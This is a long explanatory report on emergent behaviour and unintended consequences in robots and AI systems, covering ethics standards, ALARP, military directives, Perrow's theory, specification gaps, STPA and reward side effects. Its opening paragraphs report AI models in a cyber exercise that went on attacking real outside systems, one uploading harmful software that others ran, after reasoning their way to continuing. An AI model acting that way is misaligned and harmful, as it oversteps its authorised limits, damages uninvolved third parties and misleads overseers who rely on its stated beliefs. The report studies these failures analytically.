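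The models behaved differently from one another when they reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it, including one at a security company that the model had not set out to attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

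Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July the company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that a test uses to run a model. By the end of August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company blamed both operational security and the models' own behaviour. The September assessment identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

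Anthropic based the change on experiments and a closer reading of the transcripts. Researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model usually continued its attack in the reruns, so its decision to stop originally may have been luck. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

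The intentions that failed were mostly Anthropic's. The outside organisations certainly did not want intruders, but they had no part in the tests. The models' written task was to break into a machine and find something, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had any goal beyond it. Anthropic was both operator and designer. As operator, together with Irregular, it meant to keep the exercise inside a simulation, but the open connection prevented this. As designer, it wanted models that behave properly even when other protections fail, and these models did not. The July explanation mainly covers Anthropic's failure as operator.

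A separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helps distinguish the two. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the access was intended, a misconfigured connection cannot explain those actions.

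The break-ins at Anthropic were unanticipated. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. The break-ins were still foreseeable, since somebody could have checked the connection beforehand, as Anthropic acknowledges. They were also emergent under the interaction definition, because they required a false instruction, an open connection and a model that would continue.

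That willingness did not depend on the connection, however. In a simulated replica of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. Proper isolation would very likely have prevented the incidents, as Anthropic believes, but it would not have removed the tendency, which could have appeared on another occasion. All of this is Anthropic's account of its own products, and the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

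### BS 8611 and ethical hazards

Conventional safety analysis works well for identifying failures like the van that fails to brake, but it was not designed to identify harms like the patient missing the porter. Two standards extend the analysis to this sort of harm. One is BS 8611, a British guide for people who design, manage and operate robots. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), the current edition, covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. It updated the first edition's table of hazards, ethical guidelines and advice on verification and validation.

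*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) gives the definitions from that first edition, published in 2016. An *ethical harm* is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an *ethical hazard* is a potential source of ethical harm. That edition listed 20 hazards and risks, including deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment.

The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) describes how to use them. Designers first identify the hazards, considering every group of people or animals that the robot may affect. They then judge how large each risk is, in numbers or in words. As a general principle, a robot should pose no higher ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. (For loss of employment this is a strange test, since a human porter puts no porter out of work.)

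Next, the designers reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, preferably by changing the design, and otherwise by adding safeguards. Finally, they check the result through methods such as user trials, software verification, expert advice, and legal or social assessment. Winfield and Winkle add that a team should repeat the assessment throughout the product's life.

Their example is an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories, recognises its owner's face and lets parents watch and listen from elsewhere. They rate the risk of a child playing obsessively as medium and suggest that the bear announce that it needs to sleep. They give a high rating to the risk that parents will come to rely on the bear as a child minder, and recommend removing that function. A conventional safety review might have dealt with the battery and the risk of tripping over the bear but left the child-minder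 function in place.

Winfield and Winkle would remove language that suggests the bear has feelings, to keep the child from believing that it does. But a bear that says it needs to sleep suggests something very similar, a conflict the paper does not discuss. A measure against one ethical hazard can worsen another, just as a safety feature added to prevent collisions kept Waymo's neighbours awake.

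The evidence that the method works is mostly case studies like this one. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* extends the exercise to Purrble, a toy that is actually on sale. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combine the method with an "ethics canvas", another tool for considering a technology's effects. Winfield, who helped to draft BS 8611, also worked on these studies, so they are not independent trials.

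They make it plausible that the method finds hazards designers would otherwise have missed, but that doesn't establish that people come to less harm as a result. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective, that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust, and that the 2016 list omitted several hazards they found, including weak security. When BSI proposed the revision, it warned that the listed remedies might not always be sufficient. Manufacturers also cannot cite compliance with the 2016 edition as proof of reduced harm, because it was guidance only and did not allow claims of compliance.

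### IEEE 7000 and values

IEEE 7000, published by the engineers' association in 2021, starts from what people value instead of a list of hazards. ISO and IEC later adopted it, and BSI's *Systems and software engineering. Life cycle management* (2023) is the British edition. The process has five parts, which the same teddy bear can illustrate:

1. **Explore the context.** The team describes how people will use the bear and whom else it will affect, such as a visiting friend whose voice it picks up.
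2. **Elicit and rank values.** The team asks those people, or their representatives, what benefits and harms they expect, how the bear might affect a person's character, and which duties it might breach. Suppose the answers include the child's privacy and the parents' peace of mind. The team then has to put them in order.
3. **Define ethical requirements.** Each important value becomes something that engineers can work with, such as "the child can always tell when a parent is listening".
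4. **Design according to risk.** The team looks for ways in which the bear could fail the requirement and chooses features to prevent them. It might wire a light to the microphone so that no software fault can leave the light off during a call.
5. **Manage transparency.** Throughout the project, the team keeps records and explains to the people affected how it dealt with their concerns.

This approach can find problems that nobody has listed, and it gives engineers a requirement to test. Ranking people's interests is the hard part. Parents may want to listen without the child knowing, and the process reveals that conflict but doesn't settle whose interests should come first. A company could follow every step, put the parents first and sell a bear that many people would find objectionable.

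International adoption of the process shows that standards bodies approved it, which is weak evidence that it prevents harm. Project records can show that the team consulted people and acted on what it heard. To find out whether children are better off, researchers would have to compare toys designed with and without the process, and follow the families long enough to notice effects such as dependence or lost trust.

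## What it means to minimise them

Minimising emergent properties and unintended consequences can mean at least four things: reducing the number of emergent behaviours, the number of behaviours that nobody predicted, the probability of harm, or the severity of any harm that occurs. A change that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others, or make them worse.

The two hospital robots that meet head-on and block a corridor show the difference. The hospital could reduce emergent behaviours by giving each robot its own floor, so that they never meet. The designer could reduce unpredicted behaviours by simulating two robots in a corridor before delivery, although the robots might still get stuck. The designer could make harm less likely by having one robot back away whenever it meets another. The consequences would be smaller if both robots pulled over to the same wall before stopping,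 because this would leave 1.6 metres of free floor, enough for a bed to get past.

Reducing emergent or unpredicted behaviours is only a means of preventing harm, and not always a good one, since some emergent behaviour is useful. Prediction helps only if somebody acts on it, because a deadlock that the designer foresees but ignores will still block a corridor.

### When a designer may stop

Taken literally, to minimise a risk is to reduce it as far as possible. A hospital could reduce the risk from a delivery robot to zero by never switching it on. Anyone who wants a working robot therefore needs a stopping rule, which is a test of whether the designer has done enough.

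The usual rule in British safety law is that risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. It goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may stop only when these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

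Suppose a hospital group runs 500 robots and could add a better sensor to each for £2,000, a total of £1 million. The sensors would prevent ten injuries over the robots' lifetime, and the group values preventing each injury at £80,000, or £800,000 for all ten. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensors. Under ALARP the group should probably buy them, because a cost 1.25 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If each sensor cost £20,000, the ratio would be 12.5 and the group could probably refuse. The law sets no exact ratio, so engineers have to argue about the cases in between.

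The motor industry uses a different rule, the *absence of unreasonable risk*. This is how ISO 26262, its standard on faults in vehicle electronics, defines safety. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. This rule sets a threshold, whereas ALARP keeps asking whether another improvement is worth making. If a driverless van is already below the threshold, its maker could leave out a cheap improvement and still meet the definition, but ALARP would require the improvement. If the van is above the threshold, the high cost of fixing it is no excuse. (British regulators also set an upper limit, above which they normally refuse to accept a risk whatever it would cost to reduce.)

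Neither rule produces a number by itself. ALARP depends on what an injury is worth, and the threshold for unreasonable risk depends on moral standards that no instrument can measure.

### The Pentagon's definition

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also sets a point at which minimising can stop. It aims to minimise the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, so its concern is harm rather than emergence. The glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", which, like leaving the hospital robot switched off, would stop the system from doing its job.

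The glossary defines *failure* broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. Its possible causes include coding errors, human mistakes, enemy jamming and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. The narrower term *unintended engagement* means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A missile that loses its target and drops harmlessly into the sea has failed, but it has not caused an unintended engagement. The duty to minimise applies only to the probability and consequences of unintended engagements, so a designer can satisfy it with a weapon that often fails harmlessly, as long as the weapon still does its job.

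The definition does not quantify "acceptable". Under the directive, a senior official oversees research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which suggests that the department did not yet have all the thresholds it wanted in January 2023. The glossary also does not specify whether to relax the mission or the standard if no design can meet the mission and keep unintended engagements acceptably rare.

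What counts as acceptable may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm and asking how the department would prevent both.

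### Two designs compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the meaning of "minimise". A hospital has to choose between two designs of robot. Design A follows fixed routes. It causes one harmful event per 10,000 hours of operation, with a severity of 1, about as bad as a bruised ankle. Design B is adaptive and chooses its own way around people and obstacles. It causes one harmful event per 100,000 hours, with a severity of 5, about as bad as a broken ankle. Expected harm per hour is the probability of an event in that hour multiplied by its severity:

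Design A: 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001

Design B: 1/100,000 × 5 = 0.00005

Design B is twice as safe on average, although more of its behaviour is unpredicted. If the hospital group's fleet runs for 500,000 hours a year, design A would cause about 50 bruised ankles and design B about five broken ankles.

| Aim | Better design |
|---|---|
| Fewer emergent behaviours | A |
| Fewer unpredicted behaviours | A |
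| Lower probability of harm | B |
| Smaller consequences when harm occurs | A |
| Lower expected harm | B |

A limit on the worst case could reverse the choice. If the hospital allows no event with a severity above 3, only design A qualifies. This rule is reasonable for people who would prefer many bruises to a few fractures, but it doubles the total harm over the year, from 25 with design B to 50 with design A.

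The hospital also has to consider how reliable these estimates are. Design A repeats the same routes, so a few months of records would reveal most of what it does. Design B keeps responding to new situations in new ways. If its true rate of harmful events were twice the estimate, its advantage would be gone. Rare disasters could have the same effect. If one in every hundred of design B's harmful events had a severity of 500 instead of 5, the average severity would be 9.95 and expected harm would be 0.0000995 per hour, almost the same as for design A. The fleet would have such a disaster only about once in 20 years, so the hospital could easily choose design B without having seen one.

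Unpredicted behaviour therefore matters even to a designer who cares only about harm, because it makes the estimate of harm less reliable.

### The argument for less interaction

The case for minimising emergence itself has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can show in advance that unpredicted behaviour is safe.
2. Interaction produces unpredicted behaviour.
3. Designers should therefore reduce interaction and complexity.

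An engineer can sometimes show that everything a machine can do is safe without predicting what it will do. This covers behaviours that nobody has thought of and so nobody can assess individually. A robot that weighs five kilograms and cannot move faster than a slow walk will not crush anyone, whatever its software does. Such limits are harder to apply to a delivery van, which has to be heavy and fast to be useful.

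Machine learning makes the problem worse. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reported in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that nobody could yet formally prove how trained networks would behave. Researchers have since proved narrow properties of small networks, but nobody can prove that a large one will always recognise a pedestrian. The premise is therefore strongest for powerful machines that rely on learned components.

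There is good evidence that interaction can produce unpredicted behaviour. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes research on AI agents that each follow their design and local objectives but together affect large parts of a society or its infrastructure. The AI company Emergence told Verdict, a technology news site, that it had put agents built on different AI models into one shared world, where one agent voted to remove both itself and its partner after the two had committed arson. Nitta, an executive at the company, said that agents built on one of the models were predictable in isolation but became less so when mixed with agents built on other models. This account comes from the company that ran the experiment, and Nitta used it to argue against relying on language-model agents alone.

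An agent built on a learned model can surprise its designers even when it works alone, so isolating it would solve only part of the problem. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that older autonomous systems were relatively predictable because they followed known rules, and contrasts them with current AI agents.

More interaction can even make a system more predictable. The hospital robots block the corridor because they do not communicate. If they exchanged a short radio message to agree which should back away, they would get stuck less often. Traffic lights similarly connect drivers who would otherwise have to guess what the others will do.

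Even if both premises were always true, the conclusion would not follow, because it also requires that the simpler system do the job with no more harm. Design A is simpler than design B but causes twice as much harm. A weaker conclusion, that designers should remove interactions that bring no benefit, is easier to defend. The linen robot does not need a connection to the hospital's payroll, and removing such a connection can only help. But the radio link between the robots prevents a known problem, so the designer has to weigh that benefit against any new problems the link causes.

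### Trusilo's swarm

Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, doubts that predictability and reliability always go together. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Trusilo argues that a drone swarm may become more reliable as a whole while its individual drones become less predictable.

In a hypothetical survey, twenty drones have to photograph a field, and each has a 95 per cent chance of finishing its flight. If each drone photographs its own fixed strip, anyone can predict where it will go, but a single breakdown leaves a gap in the survey. The chance that all twenty finish is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). If the drones instead spread out to fill any gap, and any 17 of them can cover the field, the chance of a complete survey rises to about 98 per cent, but nobody can predict which drone will photograph the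 north-east corner.

The calculation assumes the drones fail independently. A software fault they all share could bring down the whole swarm at once, and flexible routes would not help.

Trusilo's own example is a military one, the Hunter 2-S, which its manufacturer Halcon promotes as a swarm of drones that coordinate with one another. Trusilo expects such a swarm to use its drones in innovative and therefore unpredictable ways, which would make it harder to defend against. UNIDIR similarly doubts that a commander would want friendly autonomous weapons to act too predictably, since the enemy could then counter them more easily. The argument is plausible, but Trusilo supports it with reasoning rather than measurements of a real swarm.

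Opponents can reply that unpredictable drones are not explainable or transparent enough to meet the ethical principles that many armed forces have adopted. NATO's principles, for example, require AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". If a drone hits a civilian car, investigators need to know why it attacked that car, which they cannot learn from the fact that the swarm as a whole completes 98 per cent of its missions. *The Ethics of Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (2021), from the Hague think tank HCSS, warns that greater autonomy could create an "accountability gap", in which it becomes unclear who is responsible for what a machine has done.

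Trusilo answers that both sides are right, depending on the level at which one assesses the system. This works well for the survey, where only the complete set of photographs matters, but less well for weapons, because each armed drone can kill someone by itself. Directive 3000.09 makes no exception for swarms, and a single use of force against the wrong person is an unintended engagement even if the swarm achieves its objective. An armed swarm therefore has to be acceptable both as a whole and at the level of each drone.

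"Reliable as a whole" also needs a more precise meaning. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that people should judge a system's reliability for a particular task and user rather than in general. A swarm's unpredictability might make it very reliable at getting through an airfield's defences but unreliable at sparing an ambulance parked beside the runway.

### Perrow's case for simpler, looser systems

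The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case for simplicity in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators cannot see, and one component may serve several others, so it is hard to tell what has gone wrong. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have no slack between them, so trouble in one immediately affects the next.

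Complexity and tight coupling are more dangerous together than apart. Operators of a complex but loosely coupled system have time to work out what is happening, and when a simple but tightly coupled system goes wrong, it does so quickly but in ways that people understand. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a small failure can spread before anyone has understood it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, UNIDIR recounts, the operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

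A hospital could loosen its delivery system by keeping a day's supply of clean linen on every ward. The robots might still block the corridor, but no patient would go without sheets while a porter cleared it. The hospital could also simplify the system by sending one robot at a time. Perrow thought that some technologies could not be made simple or loose enough, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

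UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled. It compares them to financial trading programs, whose interactions have caused sudden crashes that the speed of the trades made worse. Under Perrow's theory, such systems are also hard to manage because they need two kinds of control that an organisation cannot easily combine. Their complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while their tight coupling calls for central control and fixed procedures, because there is no time for discussion.

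Safeguards added to reduce the risk of failure can themselves cause accidents, or a lesser nuisance like Waymo's honking. Every new part can interact with all the existing ones. A system of five parts has 10 possible pairs, and adding a sixth part as a safeguard makes 15. UNIDIR gives the example of aircraft autopilots, which have contributed to accidents even while functioning correctly, because the pilots were distracted or misunderstood what the autopilot was doing. Safeguards can also encourage people to take more risks.

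Backups can still be useful, but their value depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a main parachute and its reserve each fail once in 1,000 jumps. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million jumps. But if the same person packs both, and makes a mistake that ruins both once in 10,000 jumps, the chance of a double failure is about 100 times higher. A designer who adds a second sensor to a robot should therefore check whether it shares a power supply, a software library or a blind spot with the first.

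Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree with Perrow's pessimism. They point to aircraft carrier crews, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which work with dangerous technology and have fewer accidents than one would expect. They credit constant training, a culture that puts safety first, and letting people on the spot deal with surprises. They also believe that backups usually help and that organisations can learn from their accidents.

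Perrow's side replies that safety always competes with other goals. A commander may order radio silence to surprise an enemy, even though this prevents the operators from stopping a weapon that misbehaves. Organisations also tend to deny responsibility and report accidents badly, so they learn less than they should, and they cannot rehearse for events nobody has imagined.

The record partly supports both sides. In their 2021 framework for safer complex systems, McDermid and colleagues found that good long-term management had steadily reduced accident and death rates in some sectors, but warned that complexity is now growing faster than engineers' methods for dealing with it. Perrow's theory is consistent with the good results, because an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be extremely rare. But this makes the theory less useful to a designer, who needs to know how often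 accidents will happen.

It is also uncertain whether a carrier crew's methods would work for autonomous systems, because those methods rely on people who watch closely and step in. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among human operators is enough when a machine works largely without them. Autonomous fleets do have one advantage in learning from mistakes, since a manufacturer can send a correction to all its robots overnight, whereas a navy has to train every new sailor. But a mistake in that correction would also reach every robot, so a hospital whose robots had always backed each other up could lose all of them at once.

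## Why intended behaviour is hard to specify

To minimise unintended behaviour, engineers first have to state the intended behaviour in a specification. In theory, a good specification lets one company build an acceptable system and a separate organisation test it. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, writing such a specification is manageable for hardware, power supplies and communications, but often not for autonomous behaviour.

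### What a specification leaves out

An autonomous system works in surroundings that its designers cannot fully describe in advance. An engineer might describe a hospital corridor with 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the floor is wet or a door is open. These facts can combine in more than a billion ways, too many for anyone to decide what a delivery robot should do in each.

Certification often assumes that the possible hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they will not change while the system is in use. Fisher and colleagues consider these assumptions problematic for autonomous systems in complex environments. The assumptions are reasonable for a lift, but a hospital will probably buy new beds or move a ward during a robot's lifetime. If the robot keeps learning after delivery, its behaviour may change too.

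Other rules are missing because nobody thinks to write them down. A porter does not park a linen trolley across a fire exit, or push it between a doctor and a family hearing bad news. No job description includes these rules, because they are obvious to porters. The robot's designers have to state them, but people tend to notice such rules only when somebody breaks one, so the designers cannot tell when their list is complete.

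People also know when to break a rule. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an early human who would not normally use a hammer as a weapon, but might do so to protect a family. When a car takes over the driving, it has to follow the traffic rules and also make the exceptions, such as crossing briefly into the wrong lane to avoid a crash. Some exceptions depend on the country. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even to save a life.

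The requirements that engineers do write down can be faulty too. The Department of Defense lists several common faults, four of which a hospital robot can illustrate:

| Fault | Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Avoid obstacles" | Does a sheet of newspaper count? |
| Too narrow | "Do not touch beds, wheelchairs or trolleys" | The robot may knock over a drip stand |
| Inconsistent | "Stop whenever a person is near" and "Deliver within ten minutes" | In a crowded corridor the robot cannot do both |
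| Untestable | "Behave considerately" | Testers cannot agree on what would count as a failure |

Fixing one fault in a set of requirements can introduce another. The guidebook describes a team that wants a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. A team without autonomy specialists may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which conflict because the tool is an object. The team could instead list the objects that the arm must avoid, but the arm may hit anything missing from the list. Or the team could delete all the detailed requirements as untestable and keep only a general one, which would not tell the designer what the arm must do.

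Software can check a specification for contradictions only after somebody has translated it into a formal language. Fisher and colleagues consider it hopeless to expect existing programs to translate whole standards cleanly. One such program, ARSENAL, has trouble with the different ways of expressing "not" and with phrases such as "write access". Engineers can also derive a formal model from records of what the system has done, but this model covers only situations that have already occurred, which may not include the dangerous ones.

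### Global intentions and local instructions

Even when each robot has sensible instructions, the robots together may not do what the designer wants. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) trace unwanted emergent behaviour to the step where designers divide a joint task among several *agents* (robots or programs).

They start from a true global specification, F\*, which describes what the whole system should do. Designers usually cannot give F\* to the agents directly. Each agent may perceive only its own surroundings, and although a designer can simulate what the agents will do together, nobody can reliably work backwards from the desired result to the right actions for each one. The designer therefore writes a local specification for every agent, F₁ to Fₙ, and treats the system as correct if all the agents meet their own:

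F̂ = F₁ and F₂ and ... and Fₙ

F̂ only approximates F\*. Altmann and colleagues call it emergence when the system satisfies F̂ but violates F\*. The agents may also fall short of their local specifications, because programming and training are imperfect, but F̂ would differ from F\* even if every agent met its local specification.

This use of "emergence" is narrower than the interaction definition. A swarm of drones that spreads out over a field as planned has an emergent property under the interaction definition, but it violates no specification. The account also assumes that F\* exists and is correct. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely have a perfect specification of what they want, so there is usually another gap between what they want and what they write down.

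To demonstrate the effect, the researchers built two small grid worlds in which a pair of agents moves one square at a time. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for every target it reaches. Some agents planned their routes on a map, while others learned by trial and error. The researchers prepared each agent independently and then put the two together, as might happen when a factory buys robots from two vendors.

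In the first world, the agents should share the work of collecting coins. One agent starts equally far from two coins. If it heads for the one closer to its partner, the partner gets there first. The same thing happens at every later coin, so the first agent follows its partner around and collects nothing. In an example with five coins, the partner needed 20 steps to collect them all.

The second world has two rooms joined by a doorway, and each agent has to reach a target in the other room. Both start at the same distance from the doorway, so they arrive together and block each other. The program ended the run after 30 steps, and neither agent had reached its target.

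The researchers then changed the local specifications. For the planning agents, they penalised crossing some squares more than others. In the coin world, they made the learning agents treat a coin as further away if the partner was on the path to it. In the five-coin example, one agent then took two coins and the other took three. Across 20 random layouts, 15 of which had produced the chasing behaviour, the changes saved at least four steps on average. In the two-room world, they gave one of the learning agents an extra target, so it took a short detour and reached the doorway later. The learning agents now finished in 13 steps on average and the planning agents in 16.8.

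Changing the local specifications fixed both problems, which supports the diagnosis. The result is weaker evidence that designers can fix such problems in general, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong and tailored the costs and the detour to these particular maps. In the two-room world, only six of the ten training runs produced a working agent. The coin fix can also fail when the agents' paths cross only just before a coin.

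### A repair for the corridor

The two hospital robots that block a corridor are a case of the same gap:

- Local rule for each robot: if anything able to move is within two metres, stop.
- Missing global requirement: if two robots meet, a bed can get past within 30 seconds.

Both robots follow the local rule but together violate the global requirement, so the fix has to change the local rule. Telling every robot to back away from other robots would not work, because both would reverse, set off again and meet in the same place.

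The robots need a rule that treats them differently. For example, they could exchange serial numbers by radio, and the robot with the lower number could reverse to the last junction while the other waits. The stop rule would need an exception to let a robot move away from another. If the robots came from different manufacturers, those manufacturers would also have to agree on the message. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that standards for such exchanges so far describe only simple task structures.

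The repair works for two robots but not for three. If robots 1 and 2 are travelling east in single file and meet robot 3 coming west, robot 1 has to reverse but robot 2 is in the way. No rule requires robot 2 to move, so all three stand still. The hospital could avoid this by having its dispatching software admit robots to the corridor from only one end at a time. The software can decide using information about the whole corridor, but the robots would then depend on it and its radio link.

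### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

One method for finding missing requirements before a porter encounters them is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from the view that safety is an emergent property. It treats accidents as failures of control, so engineers look for commands that could lead to harm, whether or not any part has broken. The method's 2018 handbook, by Leveson and John Thomas, sets out the steps. The hospital could apply them to its two robots as follows.

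The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent. The hospital might choose injury to a person (L1) and treatment that comes too late (L2).

**Hazards.** In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Two examples are a robot moving too close to a person (H1), which could lead to L1, and robots leaving too little room for a bed (H2), which could lead to L2. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "robots must leave room for a bed, or make room within 30 seconds".

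The team draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Staff at the porters' desk can pause the dispatching software, which assigns trips to the robots and receives their positions. Inside each robot, a controller sends "stop" and "go" commands to the wheels and receives distances from a laser scanner. The diagram shows two gaps. The scanner measures how far away an object is but does not identify it, and a porter pushing a bed cannot command a robot.

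**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team considers what could happen if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. The results for "stop" might include these:

| The "stop" command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Is missing | A robot drives on as a patient steps out of a doorway | H1 |
| Is present | A robot stops in the middle of the corridor in front of a bed | H2 |
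| Comes too late | A robot brakes only after it has touched the patient | H1 |
| Lasts too long | Two robots each stay stopped because of the other | H2 |

The last row shows the deadlock. The problem in the second row is simpler, because even one robot in the middle of the corridor leaves too little room for a bed. Testers could easily miss this if they tried the robot with beds in a wide hall.

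**Constraints.** The team then works out how each unsafe action could happen and writes requirements to prevent it. The deadlock happens because the stop rule works only if whatever is in front of the robot eventually moves on. One constraint might be "a robot shall not stay stopped for another robot for more than ten seconds". Another might be "a robot that stops in a corridor shall do so beside the wall", which would let a bed pass a single robot.

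In an older method, *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers consider how each component might fail. This would cover a blind scanner or a worn brake, but it would probably miss the deadlock, in which the scanner, brakes and software all work. The Department of Defense recommends STPA partly because it can find hazards that come from a flawed design or from interactions between working parts, including interactions with people.

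STPA does not directly produce the probability or severity of a harm, so the hospital would need another method to decide whether the deadlock matters more than late braking. The guidebook also warns that the quality of results varies widely with the team's expertise. A team that draws only one robot in its diagram will probably miss the deadlock, and a team that does not count loneliness as a loss will not think of the patient who misses talking to the porter. With a learned component such as an image classifier, the team can write down that it might mistake a child for a trolley, but the analysis will not show which lighting or clothing would cause the mistake.

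### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

A team can go through every command that two robots receive. This is harder for a swarm of hundreds, in which the useful behaviour is itself emergent. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for showing that such behaviour is safe, which they adapted from guidance on machine learning. Their example is a public cloakroom where a swarm of robots collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 people. The process has six stages:

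1. Scoping: the team describes the robots and the room, and identifies hazards at the level of the swarm, such as a blocked route.
2. Safety requirements: the team sets limits for the swarm, both for normal operation and for times when some robots are faulty.
3. Data management: the team decides what each robot can sense and share, and which conditions the tests have to cover. In the cloakroom, robots can exchange data only within five metres.
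4. Modelling the emergent behaviour: designers choose rules for individual robots and test whether the swarm then does its job. They may write the rules by hand, borrow them from nature or produce them by artificial evolution.
5. Verification: the team checks the swarm against the safety requirements, using simulations, physical tests or mathematical models.
6. Deployment: engineers put the rules into real robots, test them in realistic conditions, and record how they expect everyday use to differ from the tests.

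Each stage also contributes to an *assurance case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the team finds a problem, it can return to an earlier stage.

The swarm-level requirements are the most useful part for a designer who has only written rules for single robots. The cloakroom examples include:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one a day at over 0.5 metres per second without faults, and fewer than two with faults |
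| Robots standing still | Fewer than 10 per cent of the swarm at any time, outside the delivery site |
| Longest standstill | Every robot outside the delivery site moves at least every 100 seconds |
| Speed near people | Less than 0.25 metres per second within three metres of an attendee |
| Requests to people | Only one robot at a time may ask an attendee for input |

The two limits on standing still would detect different problems. If two robots in a swarm of 40 block each other, they make up only 5 per cent of it, so the swarm still meets the 10 per cent limit, but the pair would exceed the 100-second limit. Neither limit requires a clear path for people, so robots that moved back and forth in a doorway all evening could meet both.

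Some of the requirements would also be hard to test. One of them allows high-speed collisions to increase by less than 0.1 per cent when communications fail in a tenth of the swarm. If the swarm normally had one such collision every two days, that would allow less than one extra collision in about five and a half years. Only a simulation could cover enough operating time to test this. Another requirement restricts the robots to places where people carry devices that reveal their location, which is a demanding condition for people who are only handing in a coat.

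A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but the one about location devices in a simulation of a laboratory four metres square, a much smaller setting than an event with thousands of guests. They have not yet published a worked example of the whole process, and they left out robots that learn. AERoS gives designers an orderly way to write swarm-level requirements and connect them to evidence, but the cloakroom study does not show that swarms designed this way cause less harm.

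### Objectives that omit side effects

In reinforcement learning, a designer expresses the intended behaviour as a *reward function*, which assigns points to what the system does. Training then favours whatever behaviour earns the most points. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in the environment. The task part is relatively easy to write, but the other part has to cover everything the system should leave alone, and designers usually omit most of it. For example, a robot that earns points only for fast deliveries loses none for knocking over a vase on the way.

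An *impact penalty* is an attempt to protect the vase without mentioning it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, base theirs on the idea that a harmful side effect usually changes how well the system could pursue many other goals. A broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase. The designer therefore supplies some auxiliary goals, which may be random, and subtracts points for actions that change how achievable they are:

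R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

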